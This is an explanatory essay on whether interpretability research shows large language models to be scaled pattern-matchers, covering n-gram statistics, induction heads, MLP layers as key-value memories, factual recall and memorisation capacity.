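# Whether interpretability findings show large language models to be scaled pattern-matchers

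## What does it mean to call a language model a scaled pattern-matcher?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People disagree about how a model gets from the prompt to the reply. One widespread view is that it matches the prompt against patterns from its training text, much as autocomplete does, and that scale makes the result look like thought. Kelly observes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that researchers, journalists and engineers all tend to settle on some variant of "pattern-matching engine" when they want a short description. Other people think training has produced abstract reasoning inside these systems, or internal models of the world, or something that resembles neither software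 nor human thought.

Who is right affects what we can infer from a model's successes. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) notes that language models now solve problems that people used to think required precise, step-by-step reasoning. If a model does this by retrieving something close to a stored answer, its success tells us little about how it will do on a problem nobody has written up. The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare such a model to a student who has found the answer key on the internet. If training has instead built general procedures, success on one problem is some evidence that the model will succeed on others.

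People mean several things when they call a language model a scaled pattern-matcher. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, seems like the obvious way to test the claim, because researchers with access to a model can read and change any number in it. What they should look for depends on which meaning they are testing.

### How a language model works

A preliminary step splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. "Camembert", in Millière and Buckner's example, might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model then computes only the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be".

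Engineers get a model to do this by training it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how they start with random numbers, show the model a snippet of real text, and compare its prediction with the word that actually came next. A separate algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. To make a chatbot, companies follow this next-token training with further training on example conversations and on replies that people have ranked, a stage that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call posttraining.

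Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers look for almost everything inside a model either in the residual stream or in the components that write to it.

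Two kinds of component write most of the information added to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It derives three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The head scores each earlier position by multiplying the current position's query with that position's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values, weighted accordingly. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it".

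An MLP neuron (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron") works at a single position. It has one fixed list of numbers that serves as its pattern, measures how well the residual stream matches that pattern, and adds another fixed vector in proportion to the match. In symbols, with x for the residual stream, w for the pattern, v for the vector it adds and f for a simple function that mostly suppresses negative values:

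response = f(w · x), and the neuron adds response × v to the stream.

So in a plain sense, a language model consists of pattern detectors. One version of the claim that it is a scaled pattern-matcher is based only on this.

Interpretability researchers often speak of features rather than neurons, because neurons are not always the most useful unit. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that its components produce on a given input) that represents a recognisable property or concept. A much-cited example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this feature becomes active when the bridge's name appears, but also for "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures of the bridge.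 Models seem to have far more features than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because features share neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap, and the overlaps cause little interference because most concepts are absent from most texts.

"The program" can therefore mean either the code that multiplies these vectors or the weights. People write the code, which is conventional software and would run just as well with random weights, though it would produce gibberish. The difference between a model that can translate Dutch and one that cannot is in the weights, which no person chose. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, compared this to gardening when speaking to Quanta Magazine. You can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" So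 nobody can answer the question about pattern matching by reading the source code, or by pointing out that a model runs on an ordinary digital computer.

### Pattern matching in ordinary software

In conventional systems, "pattern-matcher" has fairly exact meanings. A string search finds every place where a given sequence of characters occurs in a text. A hash table stores pairs of keys and values and uses each key to compute where its value is stored, so a key with one letter changed will normally return nothing. A rule list tries conditions in order and acts on the first that fits. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, published in 1966, worked roughly like this. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of its rules: "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?", and any message with the word "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are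 you thinking of?" A programmer chose each of these patterns and can identify which one produced a given output.

The n-gram model is the closest conventional relative of a language model, because it does the same job. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the model predicts the next word from the n−1 words before it, by counting. For pairs of words the formula is

P(next word | current word) = count of the pair ÷ count of the current word.

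Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, work this out for a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so P(am | I) = 2/3 and P(do | I) = 1/3. The word "am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so each of those continuations has probability 1/2 and every other word has probability 0. The model therefore gives the sentence "I am ham" a probability of 0.

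With a larger corpus, the probabilities begin to reflect some facts about the world. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, for a probability of 0.33. Multiplying the probabilities for each step, including the start and end of the sentence, gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The third factor is small because few people in Berkeley were asking for English food. But many word pairs still never occur. Jurafsky and Martin print the pair counts for eight words chosen because they go together ("want", "eat", "lunch" and so on), and half of the 64 cells are zero.

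Longer sequences make the gaps far worse. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct, which allows about 844 million different pairs. Shakespeare used about 300,000 of those pairs, according to lecture slides from Vassar (2025), so 99.96% of a table of word pairs is empty. The same vocabulary allows 7 × 10^17 sequences of four words. A four-word table built from Shakespeare has six ways to continue "It cannot be" and none for most possible three-word openings.

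Even the whole internet would not come close to filling the table. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, 2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. The corpus lacked only 5% of the two-token sequences but 98% of the ten-token ones. Prompts to a chatbot are usually much longer than ten tokens, so a pure table would lack an entry for almost all of them.

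Engineers work around this by smoothing or backing off. Smoothing takes a little probability from the sequences that occurred and spreads it over those that did not. Backing off drops the earliest words of the context until the remainder matches something in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu and Min, 2024) took backing off as far as anyone had, searching 5 trillion tokens of text for the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in them. The system predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, which is high for something that only counts and a fair reason to take the comparison with language models seriously. But backing off discards everything before the matched ending, so a system like this can't take account of a condition the user stated three paragraphs earlier.

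A language model produces sensible continuations for prompts that no lookup table contains, so it must generalise in some way from its training text. Everyone in the dispute can agree on that, but they disagree about how it generalises.

### Four versions of the claim

*Against LLM Reductionism* is one of several essays to object that "just pattern matching" conflates different accusations, including rephrasing material from the web, parroting, and retrieving things from an enormous table. Four versions of the claim are worth distinguishing, because a finding can refute one without affecting another.

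The word-statistics version is the claim that a model in effect tallies which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject it, describe it as the view that language models are still n-gram models on an unprecedented scale. The best-known earlier version is from 2021, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. They argued that a model's training data contain only the forms of language, that is, strings of words, and not what the speakers meant or the things they were talking about. They concluded that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, and that when its output seems meaningful, human readers are supplying the meaning themselves, because they are used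 to finding a person behind a text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues were writing about models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very old by now.

Bender still holds this position, suggesting in a 2026 encyclopedia article that reports of "reasoning" arise because the system is "modeling the distribution of word forms in text" and the people testing it mistake this for something else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Against LLM Reductionism*, has attributed the progress of newer models to larger collections of data about how people use word sequences. He holds that this data helps "pattern matching machines" but doesn't give them comprehension.

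Bender's wording doesn't limit a model to counting words, however. A system might need to represent much more than words to model their distribution well, and her wording doesn't specify how it does the modelling. Another essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, argues that the debate has lasted because nobody defined the parrot claim clearly, and some readings of it have been refuted while others still stand. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, therefore formulate a "strong" hypothesis that can be proved false. It holds that co-occurrence statistics, surface-level syntax and similar patterns of symbols ultimately explain everything a model does. If that is right, researchers should find components inside a model that respond to particular recent tokens and raise the probability of the tokens that usually came next. Two passages with the same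 meaning but no words in common should produce internal states that have little in common. If such passages instead share internal states, and changing those states changes the output, that would count against the hypothesis.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested models on tasks where relying on word statistics would lead to wrong answers. They described invented languages in plain English, with rules that conflicted with familiar patterns, and gave no examples of correct output. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules most models did, though performance was uneven. This is good evidence that superficial word statistics are not enough, but because it comes from behaviour alone, it doesn't show what the models were doing instead.

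The lookup version says that a model retrieves stored answers by similarity to the prompt. Its limiting case is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which converses intelligently by looking up its replies in a table of every possible exchange. Nobody thinks a language model is literally that, and Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity for memorising. But looser forms of the view have serious defenders. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests that apparent reasoning may be retrieval of responses from training on the basis of surface features. It cites, among other evidence, the finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". One would expect this of a store that can be searched by key but not by value. Comparisons with familiar reference works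 also belong here. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) disputes several: the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's "Wikipedia ... mashed together with statistics", the writer Ted Chiang's blurry JPEG of the web, and a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell and colleagues that likened models to card catalogues.

If the lookup version is right, a researcher should find components tuned to particular phrases or questions, each with its answer attached, and a short path from prompt to answer with no intermediate steps. Deleting an entry should remove one answer without affecting related ones. Accuracy should fall as prompts become less like anything in the training data. Millière and Buckner give some reason to take this prediction seriously. They cite experiments in which neural networks memorised millions of images with randomly assigned labels,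 where there was no principle to learn, and they recommend treating memorisation as the null hypothesis for any impressive result.

Finding the same internal machinery at work on material that nobody could have stored would be evidence against lookup. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas offer a behavioural case. They took recent texts and replaced most of the content words with nonsense, keeping the function words, the word order and endings such as "-ing". One text was an American football report from the sports network ESPN, tested on the day it appeared, so the model can't have stored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", as in the original, though it named the team as the Giants instead of the Steelers. A defender of lookup might reply that the model had stored thousands of similar reports, and that the numbers and grammar were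 enough to find them. That may be so, but the match would then be in sentence structure, with almost no shared vocabulary, and most people don't picture a search over abstract structure when they hear "database".

Millière and Buckner describe a subtler sceptical position that avoids some of these difficulties. It holds that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on inputs close to many training examples and fail elsewhere. This claim is more about where a model succeeds than how, and either stored cases or rules of thumb could produce that pattern.

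In the heuristics version of the claim, a model combines many narrow rules of thumb and has no general procedure. These rules apply to sentences nobody has seen before, so novel output is no objection to this version. For example, a system choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" might find the subject of the sentence and make the verb agree with it. Or it might make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which works for most English sentences but fails for this one. A system with enough such shortcuts, some of them correcting others, could look competent almost everywhere.

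The psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) give this version its most developed recent defence in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They asked 46 language models and two groups of people about everyday situations. In one item, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. Another item replaces Chicago with a painting. Turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either, so anyone who applied a general model of directions would find the two items equally easy. People and models both did worse on nearby objects such as the painting. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both lean heavily on pattern matching in such cases. They regard pattern matching as the way neural networks, including brains, solve problems, so they don't mean this as a criticism.

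If the heuristics version is right, a model should contain many partly redundant detectors, each tied to particular content or a particular format, whose outputs add together. Mistakes should cluster where the rules conflict or where none applies. Evidence against this version would be a single set of components that performs the same operation whatever the content, and whose removal disables that operation in every case. Behaviour can hint at such a general mechanism. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where verbs stood right next to their subjects. The models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two, and where a nearest-noun rule would often have failed. There may be no sharp line between pattern recognition and reasoning, though. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*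 treats them as ends of a spectrum, and a model could well sit at different points on it for different tasks.

The remaining version, the any-mechanism one, counts whatever a model does as pattern matching because the model consists of detectors that respond to patterns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas come close to this version when they describe cognition as "pattern matching all the way down". They mean it as praise for pattern matching, which they call a key ingredient of real intelligence. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then essentially everything in their paper is pattern matching. Both a tally of word pairs and a circuit that carries out long division would fit this version. It is hard to test because it is hard to think of a discovery inside a model that would count against it.

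It is a mistake to defend the any-mechanism version and then draw the conclusions of a stricter one, for instance that a model cannot handle a problem unlike those in its training data. Kelly explains the mistake using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what problem a system solves, what representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and what physical machinery carries them out. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" is a reasonable name for the problem that training sets, but tells us almost nothing about the procedure. Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy. People infer that because next-token prediction shaped a model, predicting tokens is all it does and it therefore cannot reason. Knowing the goal of training does not tell us which procedure the model uses to meet it, just as knowing that a program sorts lists does not tell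 us which sorting algorithm it runs.

### Three senses of "alien"

Some people who reject the comparison with software call language models alien, and the word is no clearer than "pattern matching".

Calling a language model a scaled pattern-matcher may mean that its processing is unlike human thought. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas deny this even for the nonsense texts, which most readers would find impossible to understand. They think a person uses the same process to read a blurred word with the help of the sentence around it. Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position. They think features serve many of the functions that concepts serve in people, but that models, unlike human cognition, run many different mechanisms side by side on the same task.

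Calling a language model a scaled pattern-matcher may also mean that it processes information unlike software that people write. Programmers separate a procedure from the values it works on. A calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because the same routine runs whatever the values are. Nobody has enforced this separation in a trained network, and whether training produces it is an empirical question. A system could differ from ordinary software in this way and still have quite human habits, which is roughly what Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas believe about language models.

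The word can also mean that nobody can understand the mechanism. Quanta Magazine gives some examples of the difficulties researchers face. Models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason. They can contain several independent groups of components that do the same thing. When researchers switch off one part, others may take over its function.

A system can be very hard to read and still be ordinary software, like a compiled program without its variable names. A table with a trillion entries would be easy to read one entry at a time, but it wouldn't resemble anything in a person's head.

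### The tools for looking inside

To test any of this, researchers need to turn billions of numbers into statements such as "this part keeps track of whether the subject is plural". They have four main tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. Suppose they record the residual stream while a model reads thousands of sentences, and a probe learns to tell from the recordings whether each subject is singular or plural. This shows that the recordings contain the information in a form the probe can pick up, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, a network that processes a sentence will carry many traces of it, and a good enough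 decoder can recover many that make no difference to the output.

To find out whether a trace makes a difference, researchers intervene by changing it and seeing what happens. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), paste activations recorded on one prompt into the model's run on another, or turn a feature up or down. For the singular and plural case, Millière and Buckner cite a decisive experiment of this kind, in which researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Erasing a mere by-product would not have changed its performance.

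Researchers need some idea of where to look before they can use probes or interventions, and a sparse autoencoder helps supply one. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary. Because it can use only a few directions at a time, the ones it learns often correspond to something people can name. Anthropic researchers used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one for transit infrastructure that covers trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

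A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known early example, which Kelly describes, consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. An attribution graph is a newer way to trace such connections. Researchers build a more readable stand-in for the model, with features in place of neurons, run it on a single prompt, and map which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The map is partial and the stand-in only approximates the original, so researchers usually check the important links by intervening on the model itself.

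Even a successful intervention can prove less than it seems to. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers commonly set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: it must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and be capable of getting the thing wrong. The bridge feature meets these conditions fairly well. When the Anthropic researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of explaining that it was an AI without a body. The feature plainly influences what the model writes, and here it was active when there was no bridge. Beckmann and Queloz count this as evidence for something like a concept. The feature also responds to the bridge in English, other languages and photographs, which is evidence against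 the word-statistics version. None of this is evidence against the heuristics version, because a system made up entirely of rules of thumb could have a very good detector for bridges.

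## How much of a model is copying, word statistics and stored lookup?

Counting word sequences reproduces a large share of a small language model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers and tried to imitate each prediction with a simple rule based on counts from the same training text. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and, for each one, keeps it, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. It then counts which tokens followed the resulting pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

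Nguyen did this for Wikipedia and for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. On stories outside the training data, the best-fitting rule had the same top choice as a 160-million-parameter model for 79% of tokens. On unseen Wikipedia text, it matched a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 68% of tokens. Both rates are higher than the models' accuracy at predicting the actual next token, which was about 70% on the stories and 55% on Wikipedia.

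However, these percentages overstate how well the rules predict the model's output, because for each token Nguyen compared up to 378 rules with that output and kept whichever came closest. The method needs the model's output to choose a rule, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do. When Nguyen used a single fixed rule, backing off to the longest match in the training text, agreement fell to 57% on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, since they don't show why a particular rule fits at a particular point.

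During training, the story model's predictions first came to resemble those of simple rules based on counts over short contexts, then moved away from these and closer to counts over six or seven tokens. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters made models better at predicting text but hardly changed how well the rules fitted them. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Nguyen thinks state-of-the-art models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

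*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested whether transformers are good at learning n-gram models, as they should be if they are essentially n-gram counters. A transformer can in principle represent any n-gram model, but when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary, trained transformers did worse than plain counting methods. Word statistics are therefore a fair rough description of what small models output on simple text, but a poor account of how they produce it.

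### Copying from the prompt

Nguyen's rules draw only on training text, but the prompt often contains the best clue. If a story has introduced a Dr Quillop, the same surname will probably follow the next "Dr", even if no training text mentions anyone of that name. Attention heads called induction heads make this kind of prediction, and researchers understand them about as well as anything else in a transformer.

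The general pattern is A B ... A, where the model should predict B. This prediction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose that "Dr" and "Quillop" are single tokens. In the earlier layer, one head copies the identity of each token's predecessor into the residual stream at that token, so the stream at "Quillop" also records that "Dr" came just before. At the second "Dr", a head in the later layer computes a query that matches any position whose recorded predecessor is "Dr". The position of "Quillop" gets a high score, so the head adds that position's value, which carries the token's identity, to the stream at the second "Dr". This makes "Quillop" a more probable next token.

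An induction head depends on labels that a head in an earlier layer writes, which is why *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

Neither head needs a stored entry for Dr Quillop. One copies whatever token came before, and the other checks whether two tokens are the same, whichever tokens they are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice. Training statistics don't help here because the sequence is new, but the heads still pick out the right earlier position and raise the probability of the right token. Olsson and colleagues write that the heads are "not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics". An induction head is a small general procedure that a programmer could write in a few lines. Many people would call it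 pattern matching because it copies, but it is a counterexample to the word-statistics version of the claim, and also to the lookup version, because the answer was never stored.

It is less certain how much of a model's behaviour depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, the models abruptly formed induction heads and, at the same point, became much better at using context. The researchers measured this improvement by comparing prediction errors at the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Changes to the architecture that shifted the formation of the heads also shifted the improvement. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the benefit of context, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models contain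 fuzzier versions of these heads, which complete a pattern when the earlier tokens merely resemble the current ones.

Later experiments on larger models have confirmed that induction heads matter, but have also shown their role to be narrower. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Switching off one induction head made little difference, but switching off more than three effectively removed the model's ability to detect the target patterns.

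*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) distinguished induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact signal of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as "give the opposite". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found, in line with Yin and Steinhardt's results, that removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning a task from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the general improvement in prediction that comes with a longer text. Models therefore do more than copy when they learn from a prompt.

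### Lookup by similarity

The attention head and the MLP layer both have the form of a lookup, which is probably the best structural argument for the lookup version. For attention, write q for the query at the current position, and k_j and v_j for the key and value at each position j. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

weight_j = exp(q · k_j) ÷ (sum of exp(q · k_m) over all positions m)

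output = sum over j of weight_j × v_j.

If three positions score 5, 2 and 0, their weights are about 95%, 5% and less than 1%. The output is mostly the first position's value, with a little of the second's.

For an MLP layer, one simply adds up the formula for a single neuron over all the neurons in the layer:

output = sum over i of f(x · k_i) × v_i.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out the similarity between feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, and key-value memories. Each neuron's pattern k_i works as a key, and the vector v_i that it adds works as the value. Unlike in attention, the strengths of the matches don't have to sum to one. If MLP layers are memories, most of a typical transformer is memory, because these layers hold about two thirds of its parameters.

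A hash table is also a set of keys and values, but it behaves quite differently.

| | Hash table | Attention head | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the keys come from | A program stores them | The head computes them from the prompt | Training sets them once |
| What counts as a match | The identical key | Any key, to a degree | Any key, to a degree |
| What comes back | One value, or nothing | A weighted average of values | A weighted sum of values |

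In a transformer, unlike in a hash table, similar vectors produce similar results, and an input that matches nothing well still gets a blend of the best matches. This alone lets a model generalise in a way that a hash table cannot.

Calling an operation a soft lookup doesn't tell us how abstract the match is. The vectors that a layer compares come from all the layers before it, and those earlier layers determine which inputs count as similar. They might place two sentences close together because the sentences share a last word, or because both make the same point in different languages.

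Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons from the model, which has 4,096 per layer. For each one, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that produced the strongest response and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Neurons in the upper layers responded more to topics or meanings, such as text about television shows or text ending partway through a range of times.

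The values fit the idea of a stored answer less well. Geva and colleagues translated each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that actually followed in the text that triggered the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, agreement rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. Some individual neurons do fit the idea well. For example, one neuron's value predicts "part", and 92% of its top 50 triggers continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

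A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. When one neuron agreed with the layer, the word was often a very common one like "the" or "of", or the input was under five tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons together. The key-value reading remains popular, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers it as one interpretation of these layers. But when hundreds of detectors combine to produce a word that none of them ranks first, the process is closer to the heuristics version than to a database.

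### Recalling a fact

The comparison to a database is strongest for facts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Dehaene, Naccache, Neel Nanda and colleagues discuss a paper from Anthropic. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains there how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

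At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model first combines the information that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one was "Michael". This combination acts as a key, and the MLP layers respond to it by adding facts about Michael Jordan to the residual stream. Nanda describes the MLP layers here as "essentially a database lookup". They add "basketball", but also "Chicago" and other associations, because the words that indicate which fact is needed haven't appeared yet. Once they have, later processing retrieves the relevant fact and the model outputs "basketball".

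This account explains some things that a table of questions and answers would not. The same "basketball" information can help the model answer a question about Jordan's sport or make it more likely to mention a basketball stadium in a news article about him. Nanda argues that since many parts of a model can use the concept, it makes sense for training to produce one shared direction for "basketball", much as programmers give a module a standard interface. The account also fits models' trouble with learning "B is A" from "A is B", since only Jordan's name serves as a lookup key.

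Other research has made factual recall look less like a database query, which would find one record and read one field. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms of different kinds, whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. Roughly, one contribution can favour many things associated with the Colosseum and another can favour countries in general, but only Italy is supported by both.

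There is also redundancy among the layers that process the name itself, before any fact reaches the end of the sentence, according to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). So there is no single entry to delete, as there would be in a literal lookup table. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in models based on Alibaba's Qwen depends more on early attention layers than it does in GPT-style models. The MLP layers may therefore act as the database only in some model families.

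Google DeepMind researchers tried to read a model's stored facts directly, using the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers that turned an athlete's name into the right sport 86% of the time, but they mostly failed to work out how the layers did this, partly because models seem to spread facts over many neurons. The layers' inputs and outputs resemble those of a lookup table, but nobody has identified the individual entries.

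### How much a model can memorise

A model can recite a passage because it has memorised it, but it can also produce a correct text that it has never seen, such as the answer to a sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate these cases with a second, reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. What counts as memorised is the extra probability that the trained model gives a passage, measured in bits:

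bits memorised = log₂ (probability under whichever model gives more ÷ probability under the reference model).

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2, the trained model has memorised 9 bits. If both models predict the digits of 2 to the power of 100 equally well, those digits don't count as memorised.

To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

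Under this limit, a large language model cannot store all its training text as a literal table. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. This assumes that the figure holds at that size, as the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters. A model can also use its capacity unevenly, keeping a famous speech word for word while retaining nothing specific from most web pages.

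Facts take much less space to store than text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, from experiments with artificial facts, that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The largest models have that many parameters, so they could plausibly store an encyclopaedia's worth of facts.

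Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models largely memorised small datasets, but once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each text and began to learn general patterns. Memorisation and generalisation can also develop together. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of open models, through training. By step 10,000 the model could already reproduce more than 80% of the material it would end up memorising, and its scores on a test of basic grammar reached their first plateau at about the same time. Counting either memorisation or grammar learning as the model's "real" method therefore seems arbitrary.

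### Removing memorised material from the weights

If recitation and reasoning use different parts of the weights, researchers should be able to damage one and spare the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to a considerable extent in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move slightly in a given direction.

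Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised passages, since a small change in the wrong direction is enough to spoil an exact recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over many texts, a direction used by only a few passages looks almost flat, while one shared by many texts stays clearly curved. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised material to lie in directions with low average curvature.

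They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. Then they removed the flattest directions from two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, but didn't need them to choose the directions.

Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised passages, producing 48 tokens exactly after a 64-token opening. Afterwards it completed only 3.4% of them, and only 16.1% of a set of historical quotations that were not used to tune the method. It became somewhat worse at predicting text in general, but the effect on its other abilities varied widely.

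| Ability | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. It still recalled common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, about as well as before, but its accuracy on rarer types, such as the chief executives of companies, fell by as much as 78%.

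The contrast between the two kinds of factual question is informative because they differ mainly in where the answer is. It is partly expected, though, because the edit did not change the attention heads, which copy the answer when it is in the prompt. The logic results are harder to dismiss, because one test used an invented language whose rules appeared in the prompt, so the model had no stored answers to use.

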